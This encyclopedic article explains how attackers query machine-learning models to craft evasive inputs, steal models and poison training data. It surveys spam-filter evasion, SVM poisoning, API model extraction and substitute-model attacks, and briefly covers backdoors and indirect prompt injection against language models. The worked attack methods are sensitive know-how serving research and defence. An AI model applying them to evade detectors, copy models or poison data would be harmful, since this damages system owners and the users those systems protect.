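# Using knowledge gained by querying an AI model to craft adversarial inputs and poison its data

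## What querying a model reveals and how that knowledge can be used

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. In some of these attacks, an outsider starts by using a model as any user would, and works out from its answers how it decides, what it relies on or what its developers trained it on. The outsider can then design an input that the model will get wrong, or plant harmful data where the developers will collect it for their next version. Researchers demonstrated early forms of this on spam filters in 2004. The same approach now threatens image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots.

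### How a model turns data into answers

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, describe most machine-learning models as functions of the form $h_\theta(x)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers called features: the brightness of each pixel in an image, say, or how often certain instructions occur in a program file. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine how the features combine into an output. (With neural networks most people call the parameters "weights".) Training is the search for good values of $\theta$. In supervised learning, where every training example comes with its correct answer $y$, the learning algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make the average error over the $n$ training examples small:

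$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $l$ measures how far the model's output for one example is from the right answer. After training, developers usually freeze the parameters and run the model on new inputs, which is called inference.

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as malicious and benign files. The inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another make up its decision boundary. For a model with two features, one could draw this boundary as a line on paper. Nobody can draw it for an image with a million pixels, but in both cases an input close to the boundary needs only a small change to end up on the other side.

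High accuracy protects a model less than one might expect. Papernot and colleagues explain that learning theory guarantees a low error only on average, for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A model can therefore be badly wrong about rare inputs and still score almost perfectly on a test, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to a mismatch between the training data and the inputs at inference, which an attacker creates by changing the data at either stage.

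### What comes back from a query

Companies that host a model usually let outsiders use it through an API (application programming interface), which accepts inputs and returns the model's answers. A query is a single input sent to observe the answer. Someone who can see the answers but not the parameters, code or training data has black-box access. How much a query reveals depends on what the API returns.

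Suppose a malware detector returns the probability that a file is malicious. An attacker submits a file and gets 0.90, then removes one feature, resubmits the file and gets 0.60. The attacker has learned from two queries that this feature matters a good deal, at least for this file. If the detector had returned only the label "malicious", both answers would have been the same and the attacker would have learned much less.

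An attacker who sees only a classifier's labels can still search for the boundary between them. The attacker takes one image that the classifier labels as a stop sign and another that it labels as something else, blends them half and half, and queries the blend. The returned label shows which half of the path between the two images contains a change of label, and the attacker can halve that stretch again. Ten queries narrow the crossing point to about a thousandth of the path ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls attacks that use the model's confidence "score-based" and those that use only labels "decision-based". It reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to produce an input that fools a classifier.

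A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that might come next. Some APIs return some of those probabilities or let the user adjust them, while others return only the finished text. Free text can be very informative because a user can ask a chatbot directly about a topic, a source or an instruction. But it is unreliable as a measurement, since the wording may vary from one run to the next and what a model writes about its own training may be false.

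### Map, craft and place

An attack that uses this knowledge has three steps. The attacker first maps the model, querying it many times to learn how it decides, what it relies on or what it was trained on. The attacker then crafts an input or a piece of training data, and finally places it where the model or its developers will pick it up. Papers tend to focus mostly on mapping and crafting, though placement can be harder.

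Attackers often map a model and craft an adversarial input at the same time, by altering the input and querying until the answer changes. Alternatively, they can build a substitute model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by a US non-profit research organisation, describes how an attacker can query a target repeatedly and use the stored answers as labels to train a separate model that imitates it. The attacker can then inspect every parameter of the imitation and design attacks on it. Those attacks may also work on the original, because an attack designed on one model can succeed on another, an effect known as transfer. MITRE warns that defenders find this offline preparation hard to counter, because it sends them no traffic.

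An attacker can put content crafted with this knowledge where the trained model will encounter it, such as on a road in view of a car's camera, in a file that a scanner will inspect, or on a web page that a chatbot will retrieve to answer a question. An input designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. With language models, the content may instead contain instructions that the model processes while performing a task for someone else, which is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this attack to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Both kinds of attack can work as soon as the model processes the content, and neither changes the model's parameters.

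The other place an attacker can intervene is the data pipeline, where developers collect or buy data, filter it, label it and train on it. Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. Its effect appears only after the next round of training, but it may persist after the planted data is removed, because the behaviour is now encoded in the model's parameters. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. For a backdoor to work, someone has to get poisoned data into the training set and later get the trigger into the finished model's input.

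An attacker who wants to poison a model's data can query only the current version, but the poison is meant for a later one, which may have a different design, different data and different filters. What the attacker learns from querying is useful to the extent that the two versions are similar. This problem mostly doesn't arise with adversarial examples.

Some systems keep learning from what users send them, so an attacker can query the model and poison its data through the same channel. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations. Users poisoned it, and Microsoft took it down, in less than 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case at VirusTotal, a service that collects and analyses suspicious files. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family, which led the classifier to mislabel that family.

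### Two meanings of data weighting

People who discuss what a model "gives weight to" may mean either of two things, and an attacker would use them differently.

Reliance is how strongly a model depends on a feature or source when it answers. The malware detector above relied heavily on the feature whose removal cut its score from 0.90 to 0.60. A chatbot with retrieval might rely on an encyclopaedia page more than on a forum post when it retrieves both. Queries are a good way to measure reliance because they let someone change part of the input and see how the answer changes.

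Training share is the proportion of the training data that each source supplies. An attacker has to infer it from patterns across many answers because no single answer reveals it. The closest research is on property inference, in which an attacker interacts with a model to learn an overall fact about its training set, such as the fraction of records with a certain attribute. Researchers formalise it as a game in which a challenger trains two models on data with different fractions of the attribute, and the attacker must tell which is which. Vassilev and colleagues cite one method that recovers the exact fraction. They also cite work in which poisoning the property of interest made the models easier to tell apart, the reverse of using queries to guide poisoning.

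How much a model's answers rely on a source can differ greatly from that source's share of the training data. A website that supplies a millionth of the training text may be nearly the only source on some rare medicine, so answers about that medicine would depend on it almost entirely, while a huge source may contribute almost nothing to them. Knowing what a model relies on can help an attacker decide what to put in an input, or in a page that a chatbot will retrieve. Training share is more relevant to deciding which data supplier would be worth corrupting, though an attacker interested in the rare medicine would do better to find out who writes about it than which source is biggest.

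### Where outside data enters the pipeline

Developers of large models cannot write all their training data themselves. Vassilev and colleagues describe a typical chatbot pipeline that starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast quantity of raw internet text. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller and more carefully made datasets. MITRE also mentions the labelling services that companies hire for private datasets and the processes that gather feedback.

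| Stage | What arrives from outside | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Text and images from public websites | Anyone who publishes on a collected site, or buys a lapsed domain on a dataset's list of addresses |
| Purchase and labelling | Ready-made datasets, and labels for private ones | Dataset publishers, vendors, labelling firms and their workers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers written by people | The contractors or volunteers who write them |
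| Training on preferences | Prompts, and human judgements of which answer is better | The people who write or rate them |
| Updates after release | Conversations, feedback and newly submitted samples | Ordinary users |

Data procurement covers the points in this table at which developers obtain data from someone else. The source may also be a model, as in distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of another. Filtering adds no data, but it determines which data is kept, so an attacker who understood the filter would have an advantage.

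Pre-training uses a very large amount of low-quality text, while fine-tuning uses much smaller, high-quality datasets. A hundred bad examples would be a negligible share of the pre-training data but could be a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning data is harder to tamper with, however, because few people write it for large laboratories, whereas anyone can put up a web page that might be used in pre-training.

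### What attackers know and what they want

NIST's taxonomy classifies attackers by how much they know about a model. White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to test a defence against the worst case. Black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what they learn from queries. Gray-box attackers fall anywhere in the wide range between. They might know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data resembling the training set. Mapping a model through queries moves an attacker from black-box towards white-box knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues write that copying a model is often "a step toward other attacks", because the attacker can then use stronger methods that require white-box or gray-box knowledge.

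Attackers can also learn about a model without querying it. MITRE lists other sources, including papers by the target organization's employees, company blogs, public datasets and openly available models that resemble the target model.

NIST sorts attackers' goals into violations of availability (keeping others from using the system), integrity (making it give the outputs the attacker wants) and privacy (extracting its training data or its design). For generative models it adds misuse (getting around the owner's restrictions). Most of the attacks relevant here target integrity. NIST classifies copying a model or inferring facts about its training data as a privacy violation, so one campaign may violate privacy while the attacker studies the model and integrity once the attack succeeds.

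MITRE arranges its catalogue by what attackers do. The 2026 version has 16 tactics, including "AI Model Access", which covers access through an API, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers training substitute (or "proxy") models and crafting adversarial data. MITRE also labels each technique by the strength of the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" mean the evidence is stronger. MITRE labels evading a model and poisoning training data "Realized", copying a model through repeated queries "Demonstrated", and working out a model's general family "Feasible".

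That pattern is weak evidence that attackers manage evasion and poisoning without much mapping of the model, because MITRE labels each technique separately and a victim who finds a malicious file may be unable to tell how many queries went into making it.

### How much mapping adds

Mapping a target through queries adds $p_1 - p_0$ to an attacker's chance of success, where $p_1$ is the chance after mapping and $p_0$ is the chance for the same attacker, with the same ability to place content, without any queries to the target. An experiment that reports a success rate of 90% after thousands of queries has measured only $p_1$. If a generic attack would have succeeded 85% of the time, the queries added five percentage points, though they may also have reduced the resources the attack required or made it harder to notice.

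Some evidence suggests that $p_0$ is often well above zero. Vassilev and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers trained a group of substitute models without querying the target, and relied on transfer. Real attackers also seem to make do with crude methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy summarises, found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the optimisation methods common in research. Even this isn't a clean case of $p_0$, however, because a phisher who tries one crop after another until a page gets through is in a sense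 querying the detector.

Success in a laboratory also doesn't show whether a particular attacker could carry out the attack in practice. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) argue in *FRAME* that most evaluations of these threats measure technical robustness and neglect the deployment around the model. Their method for scoring risk combines published success rates with the severity of the harm and the feasibility of the attack for one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee. One item on their questionnaire is how easily that person could manipulate the model's inputs. An attacker who knew exactly how a model behaved but had no way to introduce adversarial inputs or poisoned data would pose little risk of causing a wrong answer.

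Querying may well matter less for data poisoning than for evasion. Vassilev and colleagues list query access as the capability behind black-box evasion, but for poisoning they list control over some of the training data, and an attacker with that control can poison a model without querying it. Querying could still help the attacker choose a topic on which the model has few sources, design the poison on a good imitation of the model, or check after the next release whether the poison worked.

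## 2004 to 2012: probing spam filters and corrupting their training

Email gave researchers an early way to measure how much querying a filter helps an attacker. Anyone could open an account with a webmail provider, send it test messages and see which ones got past the spam filter. Spammers could also influence the training data, because filters learned from the mail that people received.

### A spammer who already knows the filter

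Many spam filters of the time gave every word a weight and added the weights up. In a naive Bayes filter, then the most popular kind, the weight of a word $w$ depends on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail:

$$\text{weight}(w) = \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{spam})}{P(w \mid \text{legitimate})}$$

The filter gives positive weights to words that are more common in spam and negative weights to those more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message if the total weight of its words is too high.

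Suppose a filter blocks messages that score 5 or more. The word "free" adds 3 to the score, "pills" adds 4, "meeting" subtracts 1 and "invoice" subtracts 2. A message containing "free" and "pills" scores 7. A spammer who could read the weights would see that adding "meeting" and "invoice" lowers the score to 4, which gets the message through.

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows the filter's weights and looks for the easiest set of changes that will disguise a message. One test set contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer instead swapped words for synonyms, the filter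 missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for the possibility that a message is disguised spam. When spammers added words, it missed only 93 spam messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack. But that result depends on the spammer following the strategy the filter was designed for, and on both sides knowing each other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such complete knowledge was unlikely in practice.

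### Learning about the filter by sending it mail

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker knows which features the filter uses, but not the weights of those features. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can send any other message to see whether the filter blocks it.

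The attacker also has an ideal message $x^a$, the one with the best sales pitch, and every change to it has a cost. If changing feature $i$ by one unit costs $a_i$, then sending message $x$ instead of $x^a$ costs

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\lvert x_i - x_i^a\rvert$$

Lowd and Meek defined the "adversarial classifier reverse engineering" problem as finding the delivered message with the lowest $a(x)$, or one whose $a(x)$ is at most $k$ times the lowest. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the filter's description. Despite the problem's name, the attacker doesn't have to work out the whole filter.

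They solved the problem for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous, the attacker starts from the blocked message and changes one feature at a time to match the delivered message. At some point the filter's answer flips, so the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. The attacker adjusts this feature by binary search until the message is almost on the decision boundary, then changes each of the other features separately and measures how far it has to move before the answer flips. A feature that has to move half as far has twice the weight.

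The attacker now knows roughly how much changing each feature lowers the score per unit of cost. Starting from the ideal message, the attacker changes only the feature with the largest reduction per unit until the message gets through, since changing any other feature would achieve the same reduction at a higher cost. Lowd and Meek proved that the cost of this change is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the minimum needed to evade the filter, where the attacker can make $\varepsilon$ as small as desired by sending more queries.

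The attack is harder when the filter's features are Boolean, meaning that it records only whether each word is present in an email. Repeating a word then has no effect, so the best word on its own may not be enough. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings a message almost exactly to the threshold, and there may be a huge number of combinations to check.

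They got around this by working backwards from the delivered message. The algorithm lists the differences between that message and the ideal one, undoes any that are unnecessary, and then looks for pairs of differences that it can replace with a single new one. In the four-word filter, suppose the ideal message is "free pills" and the delivered one is "meeting invoice". The spammer restores "free" (score 0) and then "pills" (score 4), and the message still gets through. Removing either "meeting" or "invoice" would now get it blocked. But the spammer can replace these two additions with one deletion by removing both words and "free", which leaves "pills" alone with a score of 4.

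When no such step is left, the message costs at most twice as much as the cheapest evasion. If another solution needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of them would do more to get the message past the filter than two of the current changes combined, and the algorithm would already have replaced those two with it. The guarantee requires every change to cost the same.

Lowd and Meek tested this on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Using a list of 23,000 English words, the attacker changed a median of 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter. This took a median of 261,000 and 119,000 queries, respectively. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians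 fell to 25,000 and 10,000 queries, but the attacker had to change a few more words. In over half the runs, the attacker changed at most 17% more words than necessary. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a single word that flipped the filter's answer.

### Good words, with and without queries

Using 100,000 queries to disguise one message isn't much use to a spammer who sends many different messages. A list of words that the filter associates with legitimate mail would be more useful, since the spammer could add them to any message. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) compared spammers who could query the filter to build such a list with spammers who had to guess the words.

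A spammer who can query starts by constructing a message that the filter only just blocks. One way is to take a delivered message and gradually exchange its words for those of a blocked one until the answer changes. Suppose that the result scores exactly 5 in the four-word filter and contains neither "meeting" nor "invoice". The spammer adds one candidate word at a time and sees only the last column of this table:

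| Message | Score | Filter's answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Barely blocked message | 5 | Blocked |
| The same, plus a neutral word | 5 | Blocked |
| The same, plus "meeting" | 4 | Delivered |
| The same, plus "invoice" | 3 | Delivered |
| "free pills" | 7 | Blocked |
| "free pills", plus "meeting" | 6 | Blocked |
| "free pills", plus "invoice" | 5 | Blocked |
| "free pills", plus both | 4 | Delivered |

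Adding "meeting" or "invoice" to the real message would not have shown the spammer that either word helps, because neither is enough by itself to get that message delivered. With the barely blocked message, one query per word is enough to show this. To find out which word is stronger, the spammer can first add a mildly spammy word worth 1 to the barely blocked message. "Meeting" would then bring the score back only to 5, which is still blocked, while "invoice" would bring it to 4 and get the message delivered.

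Spammers who couldn't query the filter had to choose words from public sources. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them. Words that were common in ordinary English helped, but it took between about 850 and 2,100 of them to get half of the blocked spam through. The words that worked best were common in ordinary text, such as news articles, and rare in a public archive of spam. The next table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the average number of queries in brackets.

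| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best guess from public text | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by querying | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by querying | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

A spammer who couldn't query the filters had to add up to 150 words to get half of the blocked spam past either one, while a spammer who could query them had to add 30. Because the success rate is the same in both cases, this is an unusually direct measure of the benefit of querying. Against the maximum entropy filter, most of this benefit came from the first few thousand queries.

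The comparison somewhat overstates how well a spammer could do by guessing. News articles were the best source of words against the naive Bayes filter but the worst against the maximum entropy filter, which took 735 words from them to defeat. Old newsgroup posts worked best against that filter. Without queries, a spammer would have had no obvious way of knowing which source to use. However, queries may not always be worth making. Lowd and Meek thought that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for a spammer who then used the word list to get 10 million emails past the filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

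Lowd and Meek also considered defences. Giving random answers near the boundary would make the filter less accurate, and the spammer could average out the noise by sending more tests. Frequent retraining was the only defence they found effective. Before retraining, word lists obtained by querying made the naive Bayes filter block 63% to 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on spam containing the good words, both blocked about as much as they had before the attack. They described these experiments as preliminary. The outcome in practice would depend on whether the provider could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

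### Poisoning SpamBayes

A filter that retrains often will often learn from mail that spammers wrote. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this against SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. The attacker's goal was to make the filter block legitimate mail, either so that users would stop using the filter or so that a particular message would not arrive.

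The attacker sends messages that the victim correctly labels as spam and includes in the next round of training. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the fraction of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the same fraction for legitimate messages. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the word, the score rises to about 0.52 and the word no longer counts in the message's favour. (SpamBayes also smooths these scores before combining them.)

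Since the scores of different words don't affect each other, the attacker can put as many words as possible into each message and corrupt all their scores at once. In the "dictionary attack", Nelson and colleagues filled the messages with either an English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet newsgroups. The Usenet version worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When its messages made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail as spam or "unsure", its label for doubtful messages. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all of the original mail.

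The "focused attack" targets one expected message. A dishonest contractor, for example, might send spam containing the names of a competitor's company, products and employees so that the victim's filter blocks the competitor's bid. Nelson and colleagues simulated this with 20 target messages and an inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 messages and correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

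Neither attack involved querying the filter. The attacker needed to know roughly how SpamBayes learned, which was public, and have some idea of what mail the victim would receive. Queries might have revealed which words the filter currently associated with legitimate mail, but a dictionary already contained most of them.

In one defence, Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each incoming message, and excluded the message from training if it made the filter noticeably worse. This caught every dictionary attack message in a preliminary test and wrongly excluded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the focused attack, because that attack affected how the filter classified a future message that wasn't in the test data. Another defence moved the filter's thresholds to compensate for inflated scores. It stopped legitimate mail from going to the spam folder,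 but almost all spam went into the "unsure" category, even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the messages.

### Evasion without recovering the boundary

Lowd and Meek's method for continuous features estimates the filter's weights before evading it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a filter without estimating the weights. It also extended the theory from linear filters to any classifier whose blocked or delivered region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

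Suppose the blocked region is convex and there are two features, equally costly to change. The messages a spammer can reach at a cost of at most $C$ form a diamond around the ideal message. The spammer tests its four corners. If the filter blocks all four, it must block everything inside the diamond, so any evasion costs more than $C$. If a corner gets through, the spammer has found an evasion that costs $C$ and can try a smaller diamond. With $D$ features there are $2D$ corners, so $L$ rounds of binary search over $C$ need at most $2DL$ queries. For 1,000 features and ten rounds, that is 20,000 queries.

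In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed to recover the whole boundary of a convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. To evade the classifier, an attacker needs only one good point on the far side of the boundary and can leave most of its shape unknown. Copying a model can therefore take vastly more queries than evading it, so query counts for copying are a poor guide to how many queries evasion requires.

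Evading a classifier isn't always easier than recovering its boundary. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues report in *Classifier Evasion* (2010) that the two are equally hard for linear classifiers. When the set of messages the filter delivers is convex, the best method they knew needed queries that grew roughly as $D^5$, where $D$ is the number of features. That is polynomial, but for 1,000 features it comes to something like $10^{15}$ queries, more than any spammer could send.

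All of these counts are for a filter that returns only "blocked" or "delivered". If a linear filter returned its score, an attacker could solve for every weight with $D+1$ queries. For the four-word filter, five queries would be enough: an empty message and one message for each word.

The theory also assumes that the attacker can test any combination of features and that the filter stays the same throughout. In practice, some combinations may not correspond to any email that someone could write, and the filter may retrain on the attacker's queries. Nelson and colleagues noted that labelling all of these queries as malicious might prevent evasion, but could also teach the filter to block legitimate messages that resemble them, in which case the queries would have poisoned it.

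### Calculated poison and substitute classifiers

The SpamBayes attacks exploited a simple word-counting rule. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, calculated the most damaging training example for a more complicated learner, the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places its boundary to leave a wide margin between two classes. Only the training examples on the margin or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary goes, so one well-placed example can move the boundary a long way.

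The attacker looks for a poisoned example $x_c$ that maximises the SVM's error on a separate set of $m$ examples:

$$\max_{x_c}\ \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max\big(0,\ 1-y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big)$$

Here $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM's score after training on the poison, and each correct label $y_k$ is 1 or −1. An example adds nothing to the sum if the SVM classifies it correctly by a large enough margin. The attacker copies a genuine example, gives the copy the wrong label, and calculates which small change to it would increase the error most. The attacker then makes that change, retrains the SVM, and repeats these steps until the error stops rising.

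Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7s and 1s, with 100 training images. In the runs they presented, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Mislabelling an image without optimising it raised it much less. The optimised images also looked more like the digit in their false label. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened towards a 1.

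This attacker made no queries but knew the learning algorithm and the entire training set. Biggio and colleagues called the assumption that an attacker knows the training set generally unrealistic, and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data from the same source. The experiment is best read as a worst case in which the training set is small and the attacker can add an example to it with any label they choose.

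Much of the same group applied gradients to evasion a year later. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), considered an attacker who wants to get a malicious PDF file past a detector. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker can calculate which changes lower its score fastest. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither its parameters nor its training data. The attacker instead gathers similar files and trains a substitute on them. Biggio and colleagues recommended labelling those files by querying the target where possible, because the substitute should copy the target's decisions, including its mistakes. (Researchers later did the same with neural networks.)

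A substitute's score can be misleading where the feature space held little training data. An attack that follows the score into such a region may evade the substitute but still fail against the target. Biggio and colleagues addressed this by adding a term that draws the malicious file towards known harmless ones, where the substitute is more reliable. The file may then need more changes, and in a PDF the attacker can realistically only add content.

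Both kinds of attacker were highly successful against SVM detectors, sometimes after only five modifications, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. The limited-knowledge attacker's dataset was only a fifth the size of the target's training set. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need the target's parameters, but it doesn't show how much the queries helped, because this attacker also knew the target's features and type of classifier and had data from the same source.

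## From 2016: copying models behind prediction APIs

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, were selling machine learning as an online service. A customer could upload a dataset, have the company train a model on it, and query the model through an API. BigML and Google also let customers charge other people for predictions, which made business sense only if buyers couldn't cheaply copy a model from its answers. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that such cheap copying was often possible.

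### Solving for the weights

All four companies returned probabilities along with labels, and all four offered logistic regression. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as the spam filters did, and converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b)}}$$

Anyone who receives $p$ can undo the conversion, because $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals the total inside the brackets. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$ and the constant $b$. $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to find them all, as with a spam filter that returns its score.

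With two features, three queries are enough:

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Returned $p$ | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | $b=-2$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.269 | −1 | $w_1=-1-b=1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_2=1-b=3$ |

The attacker can now calculate an evasion for any input without sending another query. For example, the input (1, 0.2) has a total of $-2+1+0.6=-0.4$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.40. The label flips when the total rises above zero. The second feature adds 3 per unit, so the attacker has to raise it by just over $0.4/3\approx0.133$, from 0.2 to a little more than 0.333. Changing the first feature instead would take an increase of just over 0.4.

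Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so a model that was expensive to train may cost only a few cents to copy.

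Querying a neural network also gives equations, but they can't be solved directly, so the attacker trains a copy until its probabilities match the ones the API returned. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised this to 99.96%.

### Tracing a decision tree

Decision trees needed a different method because they have no smooth formula to solve. A tree applies a series of tests to an input's features until the input reaches an endpoint, or leaf, which has a label and a confidence value. The confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to tell which leaf an input reached.

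Suppose an input has size 50 and colour red. The attacker changes the size to 0 and then to 100, and gets a different confidence value each time, so the tree must test size. The attacker then uses binary search to find that the value changes at 40 and at 60. Each of the other colours also gives a different value, so the original input's leaf contains only red inputs with sizes between 40 and 60. The inputs that produced new values lead to other leaves, which the attacker explores in the same way.

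BigML also accepted inputs with missing features and returned the value of whichever point in the tree the input had reached. This let the attacker start with an empty input, which stops at the top of the tree, and fill in one feature at a time to see which one the tree tests first. Working down the tree this way usually reduced the number of queries, from 101,057 to 29,609 for a tree with 318 leaves.

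The main tests on the live services gave these results:

| Service | Model | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon | Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree, survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched the originals on every input tested. The two attacks on Amazon cost 7 and 15 cents. For the income model, Amazon converted the inputs into other features before using them, so Tramèr and colleagues also had to work out this conversion through queries. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. The experiments show what the APIs revealed about these models, but a stranger's model might have had more features or an unfamiliar design.

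### Withholding the probabilities

An obvious defence is to return only labels. Lowd and Meek's method of searching for the boundary could still copy logistic regression models, but it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. Tramèr and colleagues used fewer queries to get a slightly less accurate copy. They trained a rough copy, queried the target on the inputs the copy was least certain about, and retrained the copy on the answers. After 827 queries on average, it agreed with the target on more than 99% of inputs. Copying small neural networks from labels took far more queries, an average of 108,200 for about 99% agreement.

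Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places made the copies less accurate, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone. (Later defences also look for suspicious patterns of queries.)

A good copy can also reveal training data. One face-recognition model had learned to recognise 40 people. An earlier method would have needed about 800,000 queries to reconstruct all 40 faces from the model's answers. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed the faces from the copy, and the results looked just as good.

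### A substitute good enough to attack

Someone who wants to fool a model doesn't need such an accurate copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out to fool neural networks using only labels, with no knowledge of the network's design and no large dataset. Their attack has six steps:

1. The attacker collects a few "seed" inputs of the right general kind. To attack a classifier of handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues used either 150 images from a public test set or 100 digits that they had written on a laptop trackpad.
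2. The attacker queries the target with each seed and records the label.
3. The attacker trains a substitute network on these labelled images.
4. The attacker uses the substitute to create new images, queries the target for their labels and retrains the substitute, then repeats this several times.
5. The attacker designs adversarial examples on the finished substitute, whose parameters are all visible.
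6. The attacker sends these examples to the target, and relies on transfer for them to work there.

The fourth step determines how useful the queries are. Papernot and colleagues had tried adding random noise to images, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from the resulting labels. They turned to the substitute's Jacobian, a table that shows how much each output would change if each pixel changed slightly. From every image $x$ they made a new one:

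$$x_{\text{new}} = x+\lambda\,\text{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big)$$

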